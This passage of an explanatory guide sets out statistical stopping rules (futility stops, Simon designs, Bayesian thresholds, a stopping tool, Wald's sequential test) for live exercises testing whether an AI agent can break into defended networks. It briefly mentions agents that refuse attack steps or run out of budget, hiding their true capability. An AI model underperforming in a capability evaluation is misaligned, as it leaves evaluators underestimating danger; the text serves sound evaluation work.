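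If a miss is the worse mistake, conditional power at the concern level is the better guide, because it measures the chance that continuing would reach the claim if the AI really were that capable. Using it also limits how much futility stops can raise the miss rate. *Futility Monitoring in Clinical Trials* (Ortega‐Villa, Grieco and colleagues, 2025) cites a result by Lan and co-workers that if the exercise stops when conditional power falls below Γ, and the design's miss rate without futility stops is β, the miss rate with them is at most β/(1 − Γ), however often the evaluators look. This is because at least a share 1 − Γ of the strong attackers that the rule stops would have failed to reach the claim anyway. In the running example, a 20% limit can raise the miss rate from 16.6% to at most 20.8%.

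Predictive probability suits evaluators who mainly want to know whether the remaining matches are a good use of people's time. Its drawback is that the result depends on the prior. If evaluators use tests of an earlier model to set a prior worth ten matches with five wins, the predictive probability at 1 win in 8 rises from 2.5% to 7.9%. Sambucini also describes a related rule based on the probability that the true rate exceeds a target. Its limit starts low and rises as results come in, so a few unlucky early results are less likely to stop the exercise.

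### Why the current rate is a bad guide

A stopping rule based on the attacker's current win rate can end an exercise too early. An attacker that loses its first match has a current rate of zero, so its conditional power at that rate is also zero. Evaluators who applied this rule from the start would stop half of all exercises after one match if the attacker had a 50% chance of winning each match.

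Waiting for more data helps, but not enough if researchers check the results many times. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues calculate that the power of a trial designed for 90% drops to 69% if researchers check six times and stop whenever conditional power, calculated by assuming the current trend continues, is below 20%.

The main example in Ortega‐Villa and colleagues' paper is LUME-Lung 2, a trial that added the drug nintedanib to chemotherapy for lung cancer. In March 2011, about halfway through, conditional power was 10% assuming the current trend continued, and the monitoring board recommended that the trial stop enrolling patients. The researchers analysed the final data the next year and found a statistically significant benefit. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues calculate that conditional power would have been 62% under the effect that the trial was designed to detect. The choice of assumed effect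 may not fully explain why the interim and final results differed. The interim analysis used local doctors' assessments of whether the cancer had progressed, while the final analysis used a central review.

One measure needs no assumed rate at all. Reverse conditional power starts from an exercise that only just reaches the claim, with exactly 7 wins in 17, and gives the chance that its early results looked as poor as the ones seen so far. For at most 1 win in the first 8 matches, it is

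[C(9, 7) + 8 × C(9, 6)] / C(17, 7) = 708/19,448 ≈ 3.6%

Ortega‐Villa and colleagues suggest stopping at 2.5% or less, which reduces power very little in their calculations. Under that limit, the evaluators would stop after no wins in 8 and continue after 1, as they would under the 20% limit on conditional power at the concern level.

All these measures assume that the remaining matches will resemble the earlier ones, apart from any change in the assumed rate. In March 2019 the drug company Biogen stopped two trials of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, after a futility analysis. Six months later it announced that the high-dose group in one of them had met its main goal. Heidebrink and Paulson (2024), in *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer’s Disease*, explain that the analysis had assumed the same effect in both trials and a constant effect over time, although protocol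 changes had altered patients' doses. The other trial still found no benefit, so the reversal did not settle whether the drug worked. The same mistake would be easy to make in an exercise. If the operators repair the agent's tools after match 5, its first five results are a poor guide to the next twelve.

### Beta spending and Simon's two-stage design

Evaluators who want several futility looks can use beta spending, which limits the miss rate (beta) the way alpha spending limits the false alarm rate. They choose a curve that rises from zero to the highest miss rate they will accept. At each look, they set the futility cut-off so that, if the attacker is at the concern level, the chance of having stopped without a claim by then is no higher than the curve allows.

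One popular family of curves, from Hwang, Shih and DeCani, is

allowed(t) = β × (1 − e^(−γt)) / (1 − e^(−γ))

Here t is again the information fraction, and a higher γ uses up the allowed miss rate sooner. Suppose the evaluators accept a miss rate of 20% and check the results after 8 of 17 matches. With γ = −4, the curve allows 2.1% by then, so they can stop only if the attacker has no wins. With γ = −2, it allows 4.9%, so they can also stop if the attacker has 1 win. Raising γ to +2 doesn't change that cut-off, because the curve allows 14.1% and stopping at 2 wins would use 14.5%.

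Spending the allowance early requires a larger sample. In an example with four looks, Ortega‐Villa and colleagues find that a trial with γ = +2, which spends more of the allowance early, needs about 34% more patients than one with γ = −4 to keep the same power. An exercise that cannot recruit more defending teams would have to accept lower power instead.

Simon's *Optimal Two-Stage Designs for Phase II Clinical Trials* (1989) describes a simpler and older method that is common in small cancer trials. Doctors treat a first group of patients and stop if too few respond. Otherwise they treat a second group and count the responses in both. Simon wrote a program that used exact binomial probabilities to try the possible group sizes and cut-offs. Among the designs that kept the false-positive and false-negative rates within set limits, it picked the one with the fewest expected patients if the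 drug is poor.

Simon limited his design to two stages because a tumour can take weeks to respond, and doctors find it awkward to keep suspending recruitment while they wait. The design has no early stop for success, since researchers often want to study a promising drug in more patients.

For the running example's two rates, with error limits of 5% and 20%, the same search gives this design:

1. Play 8 matches, and stop if the attacker has 2 wins or fewer.
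2. Otherwise play on to 18 matches, and make the rule-in claim if it has 7 wins or more.

Simon's optimal design needs one more match than the evaluators have, but it uses an average of only 10.0 matches when the attacker's true success rate is 20%. The saving comes from a strict first stage, which wrongly stops the exercise 14.5% of the time when the true rate is 50%. Kim and Schell (2019), in *Modified Simon's minimax and optimal two-stage designs*, object that Simon's optimal designs often have an undesirably high chance of this mistake.

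Simon also published "minimax" designs, which keep the maximum number of patients as small as possible. For a trial to tell a 10% response rate from 30%, with both error limits at 10%, the optimal design averages 19.8 patients for a poor drug and may need 35. The minimax design averages 20.4 and never needs more than 25. Organizers have to book defending teams in advance, so the minimax design would usually suit an exercise better. Simon gives another reason to avoid a very small first stage: the earliest patients may not be typical. The first security teams to volunteer for an exercise may not be typical either.

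### What if the evaluators carry on anyway?

Suppose the attacker has 1 win after 8 matches, but the other nine defending teams have already arrived and want their turn. The organisers may decide to continue. Whether continuing raises the false-alarm rate above the planned level depends on how they calculated that rate.

A futility rule is non-binding if the false-alarm rate stays within its limit even when the evaluators ignore the rule. The simple 8-match rule is non-binding. The claim still requires 7 wins in 17 matches, and the false-alarm rate is 3.7% if evaluators always follow the rule and 3.8% if they never do.

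A binding rule counts on the evaluators to stop. Simon's 18-match design has a false-alarm rate of 3.9% because it ends some exercises in which a weak attacker would have recovered by luck:

P(at most 2 wins in the first 8, and at least 7 in all 18) ≈ 1.2% at a true rate of 20%

If the evaluators continue after a poor first stage, some exercises will recover by luck and produce false alarms. This raises the false alarm rate to 5.1%, just over the limit.

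The FDA draft on adaptive trials generally recommends non-binding futility rules, because the decision to continue may depend on information other than the main result. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues likewise advise against loosening the success cut-off on the assumption that everyone will obey the futility rule.

Perini, Garrard and colleagues (2026), by contrast, describe a design for product tests at Meta in *Let Them Peek* that relies on teams to stop at a futility signal. They warn that a team that continues gives its product extra chances to pass, and they propose that an automated agent enforce the stop. This may suit a company with thousands of online tests, but a live exercise would gain little from a binding rule. In the running example, the 8-match rule lowers the false-alarm rate by only a tenth of a percentage point, which isn't enough to allow an easier cut-off.

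Even a non-binding stopping rule should be written down before the exercise begins. *A systematic survey of randomised trials that stopped early* (Walter, Han and colleagues, 2020) examined 52 trials that had stopped for futility and found that 58% had not specified any stopping criterion in advance. Conditional power was usually low where it could be calculated, so most of the stops were probably reasonable. But without a stated rule, readers of a trial report can't easily tell whether the researchers stopped because of the evidence or because they had lost interest.

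### A futility stop is not a rule-out claim

Stopping an exercise for futility means only that the evaluators no longer expect to show a success rate above 20%. The true rate could still be much higher, so for a dangerous capability, the most serious mistake is to read "stopped for futility" as "the AI can't do it".

Take an attacker that loses its first four matches. The one-sided 95% upper bound on its success rate is the rate at which four straight losses would have a probability of 5%:

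(1 − p)^4 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.53

Four losses don't exclude even the concern level of 50%. After 1 win in 8, the upper bound on the attacker's true rate is 47%, and the uniform prior that made a rule-in claim look almost hopeless still gives a 44% probability that the rate is above 20%.

Stopping under the 8-match rule is weak evidence about the attacker's true win rate. The rule stops 94% of exercises when that rate is 5% and 50% when it is 20%, so a stop is less than twice as likely with the weaker attacker. It also stops 17% of exercises when the rate is 35%.

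As before, excluding a 20% rate in a fixed test takes 14 straight losses by the attacker. Gehan's design for cancer trials, which predates Simon's, also uses 14: doctors treat 14 patients and abandon the drug if none respond. If the attacker wins once, the evaluators need 22 matches to exclude 20%, which is more than they have.

This suggests treating 0 wins and 1 win differently. With 1 win in 8 matches, the evaluators can no longer make a rule-out claim and are unlikely to reach a rule-in claim, so there is a good case for stopping. With 0 wins in 8, six more losses would support a rule-out claim, so the evaluators could decide in advance that such an attacker plays on until it wins a match or has lost 14. Power stays at 82.6%. Against an attacker with a true win rate of 5%, they would make the rule-out claim as often as under curtailment with the 14-loss exception, but would need 11.8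 matches on average instead of about 13.

Even a rule-out claim can be less reassuring than it sounds. Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* points out that many real attackers can retry without consequence and need to succeed only occasionally. The company, which tests AI security, proposes reporting the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If each attempt costs $50 in computing and 1 in 8 succeeds, a break-in costs $400. An attacker that succeeds just 5% of the time and tries 14 comparable networks has about an even chance of getting into at least one. For this kind of reason, the AI Security Institute's *Optimal stopping* describes a tool that requires more data before stopping when success is very rare.

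### When to stop anyway, and what to do next

A futility stop is still right when nobody will treat it as proof of safety and the remaining teams could be put to better use. If three models are waiting to be tested and only 17 defending teams are available, 9 more matches against an attacker that has won 1 of 8 may be a poor use of those teams. But stopping may save less money than the number of cancelled matches suggests. Heidebrink and Paulson note that trials spend a disproportionate share of their money at the start, so stopping halfway doesn't save half of it. In an exercise, the organisers have already built the network and may have paid for the teams' travel.

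Stopping also makes sense when the exercise can no longer answer its question. Ortega‐Villa and colleagues call this operational futility and describe a COVID-19 trial whose designers expected 4–8% of the control group to die or have another serious outcome, such as a heart attack. The trial stopped after 558 patients had started treatment and only five, across all four groups, had had one of these outcomes. An exercise is in a similar position if the agent keeps refusing to attack or the defenders have disconnected the target.

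An exercise is sometimes worth continuing even when the claim it tests looks unlikely. If many people already believe that the AI can beat staffed defences, a full set of losses by the AI may be worth having. And if a developer plans to release the model unless the evaluators find a danger, stopping early effectively means release on very little evidence. In that case, the evaluators should either continue or report that the question is still open.

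After a futility stop, evaluators should first check whether the agent was working at its best. The AI Security Institute has found that evaluations with a fixed computing budget can systematically underestimate AI agents, especially newer ones. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that evaluators can probably get more out of a model than amateurs can, but may not match a nation-state. The logs may show that the agent ran out of budget, refused a step or misused a tool. Fixing such problems is part of elicitation, the work of getting a model to show what it can do. The improved agent is in effect a new attacker, so evaluators should start a new count for its matches.

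If the agent was already working well, an easier scenario can show where it fails. For example, the evaluators could give the agent a password for the finance server and see whether it can copy the file before the defenders notice. If the agent wins regularly, they can make the scenario harder again, one step at a time. These matches help explain the failure, but they shouldn't be counted in the success rate for the original scenario.

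When the decision requires a rule-out claim, the evaluators need a separate test with the number of matches fixed in advance. They should publish the stopped exercise, including any wins, alongside it. Repeating the 14-match test until the attacker loses every match would also defeat its purpose. An attacker with a true win rate of 20% has a 4.4% chance of losing all 14 matches and passing as weak in one test, and an 8.6% chance if the evaluators run a second.

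## Do Bayesian stopping rules escape the problem of repeated looks?

The last section used Bayesian averages to decide when to give up on a rule-in claim, but evaluators can also use them to decide when to make one. After each match, they calculate the probability that the attacker's true rate is above 20%, and they stop once it is high enough. In the running example, the most obvious rule of this kind produces false alarms in nearly a third of exercises when the true rate is 20%. Many Bayesian statisticians hold, correctly in one sense, that the probability means the same thing however often anyone looks at it, which would make corrections for early looks unnecessary.

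### From a prior to a stopping rule

For win-or-lose data, the usual prior is a beta distribution, Beta(a, b). Its two numbers act like wins and losses that the evaluators have already seen, so updating it is just addition:

Beta(a, b) before the exercise → Beta(a + S, b + n − S) after S wins in n matches

The updated distribution is the posterior. *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (Ji, 2026) describes a and b as "pseudo-counts" and their sum as the prior's effective sample size. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), is therefore equivalent to two imaginary matches, one of which the attacker won.

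A posterior-threshold rule stops the exercise and makes the rule-in claim when the posterior probability of a rate above 20% reaches some level, such as 95%. Complex trial designs widely use rules of this type, according to the review *Using Bayesian statistics in confirmatory clinical trials in the regulatory setting*. With a uniform prior, the probability comes straight from the binomial formula:

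P(rate > 20%, given S wins in n) = P(at most S wins in n + 1 matches at a true rate of 20%)

Suppose the attacker wins its first match. The formula gives 1 − 0.2² = 96%, so the exercise stops after one match. An attacker with a true win rate of exactly 20% wins its first match in 20% of exercises, and each of those stops is a false alarm.

If the attacker loses the first match, the rule then accepts 2 wins within 3 matches, 3 within 6, 4 within 9, 5 within 13 or 6 within 16. Adding up the error as before gives a total false-alarm rate of 31.3%, compared with 10.6% for the evaluators who ran an ordinary significance test after every match.

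The uniform prior causes much of the trouble. It treats all success rates as equally likely, and 80% of the rates between 0 and 100% lie above 20%. The evaluators therefore start with odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the claim, and a single win raises them to 24 to 1. The formula is equivalent to the ordinary exact test applied to a record with one extra match, which the attacker won. That extra win makes little difference at the end of a long exercise. If the evaluators look only once, after match 17, the 95% rule requires 7 wins and has the same 3.8% false-alarm rate as the fixed test.

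### Making the rule harder to trigger

An evaluator who wants to keep the posterior threshold can wait before the first look, raise the threshold or begin with a more sceptical prior. A natural sceptical choice here is Beta(2, 8), which is worth ten earlier matches with two wins. It starts with a 44% probability that the rate is above 20%, and early wins move it much less:

| Record | Probability of a rate above 20%, uniform prior | Same, sceptical prior |
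|---|---|---|
| No matches yet | 80% | 44% |
| 1 win in 1 | 96% | 68% |
| 2 wins in 2 | 99.2% | 84% |
| 3 wins in 6 | 97% | 84% |
| 4 wins in 5 | 99.8% | 96% |
| 7 wins in 17 | 98% | 94% |

These are the error rates when evaluators look after every match, except where the table gives a minimum:

| Rule | Wins needed for the claim | False-alarm rate | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform prior, 95% | 1 within 1, 2 within 3, 3 within 6, 4 within 9, 5 within 13, 6 within 16 | 31.3% | 95% |
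| Same, no look before match 6 | 3 within 6, 4 within 9, 5 within 13, 6 within 16 | 17.4% | 93% |
| Uniform prior, 99% | 2 within 2, 3 within 4, 4 within 6, 5 within 9, 6 within 12, 7 within 15, 8 within 17 | 7.8% | 80% |
| Sceptical prior, 95% | 4 within 5, 5 within 8, 6 within 12, 7 within 16 | 3.8% | 79% |

Waiting until match 6 prevents absurd claims after one match, but the false-alarm rate is still more than three times the usual 5% limit, largely because the rule accepts 3 wins in 6. Raising the threshold to 99% throughout is a crude fix. The evaluators would still make the claim after two straight wins, which accounts for 4 percentage points of the 7.8% false-alarm rate, and they would need 8 wins by the end of the exercise.

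The sceptical prior does best. Its cut-offs are almost the same as those found by trial and error for the design that looks after every match, which had a false-alarm rate of 4.8% and a power of 84%. The only difference is that a seventh win in match 17 no longer meets the cut-off, because 7 wins in 17 leave the sceptical evaluator at 94%. So a Bayesian and a frequentist (a statistician who judges methods by their long-run error rates) can run nearly the same exercise, though they would describe its cut-offs differently.

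The choice of threshold matters in the same way in real trials, which usually have a few planned looks. He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From aggressive to conservative early stopping in Bayesian group sequential designs*, redesigned HYPRESS, a German trial of hydrocortisone for preventing septic shock, with a uniform prior for each group of patients. They used a posterior threshold of 98.9% at all three analyses, chosen to hold the overall false-positive rate to 2.5%. The design behaved almost exactly like Pocock's. If the drug did nothing, the design had a 1.03% chance of stopping for success at the first look, compared with 0.01% for an O'Brien–Fleming design.

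In the running example, with looks after matches 6, 12 and 17, a uniform prior and a constant threshold of 97.5%, the attacker needs 4, 6 and 7 wins respectively. These cut-offs are the same as Pocock's, so the false-alarm rate is also 5.1%.

The simplest remedy from He and colleagues is a stricter threshold early in the trial and a looser one later. In the exercise, the evaluators could set the threshold at 99.9% for the first look and 97.5% afterwards. The attacker then needs 5 wins in the first 6 matches instead of 4. This lowers the chance of a false alarm at that look from 1.7% to 0.16%, and the total chance to 4.3%. Power also falls by about one percentage point, to 84%.

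In a version of HYPRESS with four interim looks and at most 368 patients, tightening the early threshold and relaxing the late one raised power from 80% to 83%. It also raised the average number of patients from 242 to 256 when the drug worked, because the trial stopped later. The other remedy uses predictive probability for the interim looks. Some versions of it had higher power than the original and needed fewer patients on average, including one with 83% power and an average of 221 patients.

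He and colleagues argue against using a sceptical prior to make early stopping harder. They say a prior should record what people knew before the trial, and that adjusting it to produce good error rates makes the posterior hard to interpret. This is a fair objection to the last row of the table. If the evaluators chose Beta(2, 8) because it gave an error rate of 3.8%, then the 96% after 4 wins in 5 is only a number for deciding when to stop, and nobody should read it as a degree of belief. If they chose it because an earlier model won 2 of 10 matches, the 96% can serve as a degree of belief as well.

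### Does the stopping rule change the evidence?

The uncorrected rule looks indefensible by the standards of the earlier sections, but many statisticians would not accept those standards. Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Leonard Savage argued in 1963 that the rule for ending data collection does not affect what the data mean, so researchers may continue until they have proved their point or run out of money or patience.

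The mathematical argument is short. Suppose the attacker wins 5 of its first 6 matches, losing only the third. If its true rate is p, the probability of that record is p⁵(1 − p). A stopping rule says whether to continue after each result. It may make the evaluators more likely to end an exercise on a record like this one, but it does not put p into the formula in any new way. The posterior is the prior multiplied by p⁵(1 − p) and rescaled, whether the evaluators planned six matches from the start or stopped because they liked the result. *Rejection odds and rejection ratios* gives the intuition for the Bayes factor, the number by which the data multiply the odds between two hypotheses. A stopping rule makes certain data more likely to appear, but it does so under both hypotheses, and the effect cancels. (The argument assumes that the decision to stop depends only on the recorded results.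 If the organisers stop because the developer has told them privately that the agent is broken, the decision itself is evidence.)

Wagenmakers and Gronau point out in *Preprint: Five Bayesian Intuitions for the Stopping Rule Principle* that when the null hypothesis is true, the Bayes factor tends to favour it increasingly as data accumulate. Someone who keeps collecting data until the evidence supports a false alternative will therefore probably never reach that point. This protection applies to tests that give the null hypothesis its own share of the prior, such as a test of "exactly 20%" against "some other rate", but not to the posterior-threshold rule. For an attacker at exactly 20%, the posterior probability of a rate above 20% drifts up and down, and with no limit on the number of matches it would eventually pass 95%.

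In 2014 the psychologist Jeffrey Rouder used a simulation to argue that stopping rules are irrelevant to Bayesian analysis. De Heide and Grünwald (2020) repeat the simulation and then change it in *Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians*. Rouder simulated thousands of experiments, some with no effect and some with an effect drawn at random from the prior. Each ran until the odds reached 10 to 1 for either hypothesis, or until it had 25 observations. Rouder then grouped the experiments that ended with the same odds and found that the odds correctly reflected how many of them had an effect. This property is called calibration. Weather forecasters aim for it too, so that it rains on about 30% of the days for which they forecast a 30% chance of rain.

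The uncorrected exercise passes Rouder's test. Suppose evaluators test many AI models whose true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, as the uniform prior assumes. The 95% rule then leads to a rule-in claim in 73% of exercises, and 96.4% of those claims are correct. Yet the same rule wrongly rules in 31.3% of the models whose true rate is exactly 20%. These figures are compatible because the 96.4% is an average over the whole prior, under which most models have true rates well above 20%, whereas the 31.3% is the error rate for models at exactly 20%.

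The two sides mean different things by a valid rule. For Rouder, a 96% probability should be right 96% of the time across the cases the prior describes. For a frequentist, the false-alarm rate should stay within its limit at every true rate at or below 20%, whatever anyone believed beforehand. Stopping rules can push the false-alarm rate above its limit, even though they don't affect the accuracy Rouder requires.

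The first kind is only as reliable as the prior. Suppose that nine out of ten models tested have a true rate of 10%, and the tenth has a rate of 50%. Under the uniform-prior rule, testers make a claim for 12% of the weak models and 95% of the strong ones. Because weak models are so common, 53% of these claims are wrong, although each had a stated probability of at least 95%. With the sceptical prior, 1.5% of the claims are wrong.

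De Heide and Grünwald make a similar point with a default prior, which researchers use when they know little in advance. They test whether a new fertiliser changes the average height of wheat from 1 metre. When they drew the true effect from the prior, the odds were calibrated, with or without early stopping. When they fixed the true height at 1.3 metres, the odds were slightly off with ten observations, and clearly overstated the evidence when the experiment could stop once the odds reached 10 to 1. They got similar results with other plausible heights. They conclude that early stopping makes Bayesian answers more sensitive to the choice of prior, which matters to anyone who chose their prior partly for convenience.

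Some default priors cause a deeper problem, because they depend on the stopping rule themselves. A common choice for win-or-lose data is Jeffreys' prior, which is proportional to

√(expected number of matches when the rate is p) / √(p(1 − p))

Jeffreys' prior for a success rate p depends on the expected number of matches. If the evaluators always play 17 matches, that number is constant and the prior is Beta(½, ½). If they can stop early, the expected number varies with p, which changes the prior. In de Heide and Grünwald's example, where the experiment ends after three successes in a row, the prior is no longer a proper probability distribution. An evaluator who uses Jeffreys' prior therefore can't say that the stopping rule is irrelevant. People who use the prior also don't seem to believe it literally. Beta(½, ½) makes a rate within one percentage point of 0 or 100% about ten times as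 likely as a rate between 49% and 51%. When de Heide and Grünwald asked several Bayesians who use it whether they would bet on those terms, most said no.

A strict subjectivist, who uses only priors they would bet on, escapes most of this problem. But de Heide and Grünwald quote warnings from two founders of subjectivism, Bruno de Finetti and Savage, that anyone's initial opinion is vague. De Finetti wanted to know what happens when that opinion changes a little.

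Priors that evaluators would bet on are hard to find for a live exercise. Few exercises against staffed defences have produced a success rate, so nobody can check whether a prior reflects the range of attackers that evaluators will meet. This is a good reason to publish the false-alarm rate at 20% next to any posterior probability, without adjusting the posterior itself. Ryan, Brock and colleagues (2020) make the same distinction for medicine in *Do we need to adjust for interim analyses*. They conclude that a posterior needs no correction for earlier looks, but that a decision based on whether it crosses a threshold is as vulnerable to repeated looks as any other.

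Ryan and colleagues simulated a trial of a drug for acute lung failure with up to 1,334 patients and as many as 50 interim looks. When the thresholds ignored the number of looks, adding chances to stop for success raised the false-positive rate above its 2.5% target. Adding looks that could stop the trial only for futility generally lowered both the false-positive rate and power. Ryan and colleagues nevertheless suggest that exploratory trials could report posterior probabilities instead of the false-positive rate. *Statistical significance and its critics* replies that the error rate would still be high, but readers would no longer see it.

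### What the FDA's draft accepts

Drug regulators have to choose between these views in practice. FDA's *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (2026), a draft that the agency released in January, accepts both under different conditions. A company would usually define success as

P(d > a) > c

where d is the size of the drug's effect, a is the smallest effect that counts and c is the required probability. In the exercise, d is the attacker's success rate, a is 20% and c is 95%. The draft describes several ways to choose the numbers.

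One way is to calibrate them to the false-positive rate, typically 2.5% in a one-sided test. The company simulates the whole trial, including its interim looks, and adjusts c until the false-positive rate is within the limit. According to the draft, this is suitable when Bayesian methods are used mainly to run a complicated adaptive design, or when the prior contains no real information. The running example meets the second condition because its prior is uniform.

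The company can also take the posterior at face value. If it gives a 98% probability that the drug works, the company only has to decide whether a 2% chance that it doesn't is low enough. This requires the prior to accurately summarize what people knew before the trial. An exercise might meet that requirement if the evaluators had good records of a similar agent against similar defenders. The uniform prior would meet it only if they were 80% sure of the claim before the first match.

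The draft's third approach weighs the consequences. If a false claim does L₁ of damage and failing to make a true one does L₂, the evaluators minimise the expected damage by making the claim when its probability is above

L₁ / (L₁ + L₂)

A 95% threshold is right only if a false claim is 19 times as bad as a missed one. For a developer about to publish a dangerous model's weights, a missed claim may well be worse. If it is four times as bad as a false one, the threshold is 20%. But an evaluator with a uniform prior starts at 80%, and so would make the claim before the first match. That may follow from the evaluator's actual beliefs and judgment of how bad each error is, in which case the exercise is unnecessary. More likely, it shows that evaluators should not use a default prior in such a calculation.

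If the company and the agency agree not to calibrate to the false-positive rate, the FDA draft calls for other measures of performance, including the probability that a positive conclusion is correct. The company should calculate these measures under several "design priors", which describe what the true effect might be, and compare those priors with the "analysis prior" used on the data. The mix of nine weak models and one strong model above was a design prior. The draft adds that the analysis prior generally matters more when the sample is small or an interim look comes early; a first look after one match is an extreme case of both.

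He and colleagues disagree with the draft about sceptical priors. The draft says that a company calibrating to the false-positive rate can use a sceptical prior instead of changing the decision rule, because the prior counteracts lucky early results. Ji reports that the statistician Frank Harrell objects to the calibration itself. Harrell argues that decision-makers need the probability that the drug works, given the data, and that tying this probability to a long-run error rate confuses two ways of thinking.

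With 17 matches, the evaluators can meet most of everyone's requirements by setting whole-number cut-offs with an exact false-alarm rate and then reporting the posterior under two or three stated priors. Harrell would still object to this approach in principle, but it requires no extra matches, and readers who distrust one number can use another.

### A stopping tool for cheap AI tests

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) explains how optstop works, a Bayesian stopping tool that the UK AI Security Institute built for AI evaluations. As mentioned earlier, optstop requires more data when success is very rare. It stops when the estimate is precise enough, rather than testing a claim such as "above 20%".

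After each batch of results, optstop calculates a credible interval, a range that contains the true success rate with a stated posterior probability, 97% by default. It stops when the interval is narrower than a chosen width, which was 5 percentage points in the validation tests (2.5 either side of the middle). It applies the rule separately to each test item, which the model attempts several times, and to each grouping of items, usually one model on one task. For a grouping, a hierarchical statistical model pools information across items, so the estimate for an item with few attempts also uses results from the others.

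Some intervals would take far too long to become that narrow, so as a fallback the tool fits a line to the most recent widths and stops when they are barely shrinking. This saves computation but can leave a wide interval.

When a model almost never succeeds, a run of failures quickly produces a narrow interval near zero. This precision can mislead, because the rare success that would matter most for safety may not have occurred yet. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so a 5-point target effectively becomes a 1-point target.

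Pilditch tested the tool in nine settings, combining three types of score (right-or-wrong answers, grades from 0 to 10 and continuous scores) with low, middling and high performance. Almost every setting had 200 items with ten attempts each, or 2,000 trials. The tests used three older models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In every setting the tool ran in the background without ending the evaluation, so Pilditch could compare the score at the stopping point with the full score from the same run.

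Optstop would have removed between 57% and 97% of the trials. The reduction was 59–84% for right-or-wrong answers and 93–97% for continuous scores, which carry more information per trial. On a scale from 0 to 1, the early and full scores differed by 0.006 on average and by 0.022 at most. Three of the nine cells were too uncertain on their own to establish that stopping early made no practical difference, but pooling all nine put the average effect very close to zero. The main test never triggered the fivefold caution factor, because the weakest model still succeeded about 5% of the time. Pilditch tested that feature separately.

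This is good evidence that many AI evaluations run far more trials than they need. It says very little about a 17-match exercise, mainly because of the numbers. Removing 84% of 2,000 trials still leaves about 320, nearly 19 times as many as the exercise has. With a simple beta prior that treats every match alike, these are the lengths needed for a 97% interval 5 points wide:

| Attacker's record | Matches needed |
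|---|---|
| Wins about half | about 1,880 |
| Wins about 20% | about 1,200 |
| Loses every match | 68 |
| Loses every match, with the fivefold caution factor | 348 |

After 8 wins in 17 matches, the interval is nearly 50 percentage points wide. Even 17 straight losses leave it almost 18 points wide. A live exercise that used the tool's width target would never stop early. The evaluators could accept a 40-point interval instead, but they would learn little from it about whether the rate is above 20%.

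Optstop also assumes that the results within a grouping are exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. With exam questions, the evaluator can ensure this fairly well by shuffling them, and can split a mixed set into easier and harder groups. Pilditch warns that the stopping decisions may not be valid if the model drifts during the evaluation. In a live exercise, the defenders may also change from one match to the next, and the evaluator cannot shuffle the matches after they have been played.

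In one of Pilditch's simulations, intervals with a nominal probability of 94% contained the true value only about 80% of the time. Pilditch stresses that the tool guarantees the interval's width, not that it contains the true value. The tool's prior for individual items also depends on the results so far, so the argument that stopping rules are irrelevant doesn't strictly apply to those items. Pilditch replies that this prior's influence fades as data accumulate and that the important decisions, about whole groupings, use fixed priors. This is a reasonable defence with hundreds of trials, but 17 trials would provide much less data to outweigh the prior.

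Finer scoring may still help in a live exercise. In the nine cells, continuous scores needed only 54 to 142 trials, while right-or-wrong answers needed hundreds, and Pilditch recommends finer scoring where the task allows it. Evaluators could record how many of the 32 steps the agent completed, as well as whether it won. They would learn more from each match about how far the agent gets, but would still have to base any claim about its win rate on the wins.

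## Can one look after every match with no schedule fixed in advance?

Evaluators can look after every match without a fixed schedule if they measure evidence in a way that stays valid whenever they stop. Alpha spending lets them change when they look, but they can't base the change on the results, and they must set a maximum number of matches beforehand. The methods in this section need no schedule, and some need no maximum. Most of them start from the likelihood ratio, which compares how well two possible success rates predict the results so far.

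### Wald's sequential test

During the Second World War, testing new ammunition could take thousands of rounds. A general told the statistician W. Allen Wallis that an experienced officer could often tell much sooner whether the ammunition was any good, and asked for a mechanical rule that would do the same. According to Wallis's account, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020), he and Milton Friedman took the problem to Abraham Wald. Wald at first expected sequential tests to be weaker than existing ones, but phoned a day later to say they were stronger. He published the method, the sequential probability ratio test, in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

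In the running example, the test compares the concern level of 50% with the threshold rate of 20%. A win is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 times as likely at 50%, and a loss is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 times as likely. On a logarithmic scale, each win adds 0.916 to a running total and each loss subtracts 0.470. The evaluators stop when the total reaches one of two boundaries. With a false-alarm limit of 5% and a miss limit of 20%, Wald's boundaries are

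upper: ln(0.80/0.05) = ln 16 = 2.77

lower: ln(0.20/0.95) = ln 0.21 = −1.56

The evaluators make the rule-in claim if the results reach the upper boundary and stop without it if they reach the lower one. Stopping at the lower boundary is a futility stop, and it is no more evidence of safety than any other futility stop. To reach the upper boundary, the attacker needs 4 wins within 5 matches, 5 within 8, 6 within 11 and so on. The exercise ends without a claim after no wins in 4 matches, 1 in 7, 2 in 10 or 3 in 13.

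Wald also gave a formula for the average length: the expected total at the end, divided by the expected change per match. At a true rate of 20%, it gives

[0.05 × 2.77 + 0.95 × (−1.56)] / [0.2 × 0.916 − 0.8 × 0.470] ≈ 7.0 matches

At 50%, the formula gives an average of 8.5 matches. Both averages are too low for such a short exercise, because the formula assumes that the total lands exactly on a boundary, when it usually overshoots. For example, three straight losses bring the total to −1.41, just short of the lower boundary, and a fourth takes it past the boundary to −1.88. Calculating over every possible sequence of results gives true averages of 9.0 and 11.5 matches. The overshoot also makes the error rates lower than planned, at 3.1% for false alarms and 15% for misses.

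Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, point out that Wald's boundaries don't guarantee that each error rate stays within its limit. They guarantee only that the sum of the two rates stays within the sum of the limits, here 25%. The false-alarm rate could in principle reach 6.25%, so evaluators should calculate it.

Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average, at either of the two rates. According to Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Sequential probability ratio test*, the saving over a fixed test with the same error rates is in many cases half or more. (A later section reports the savings that researchers have measured in robotics and poker.)

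### Why some exercises run long

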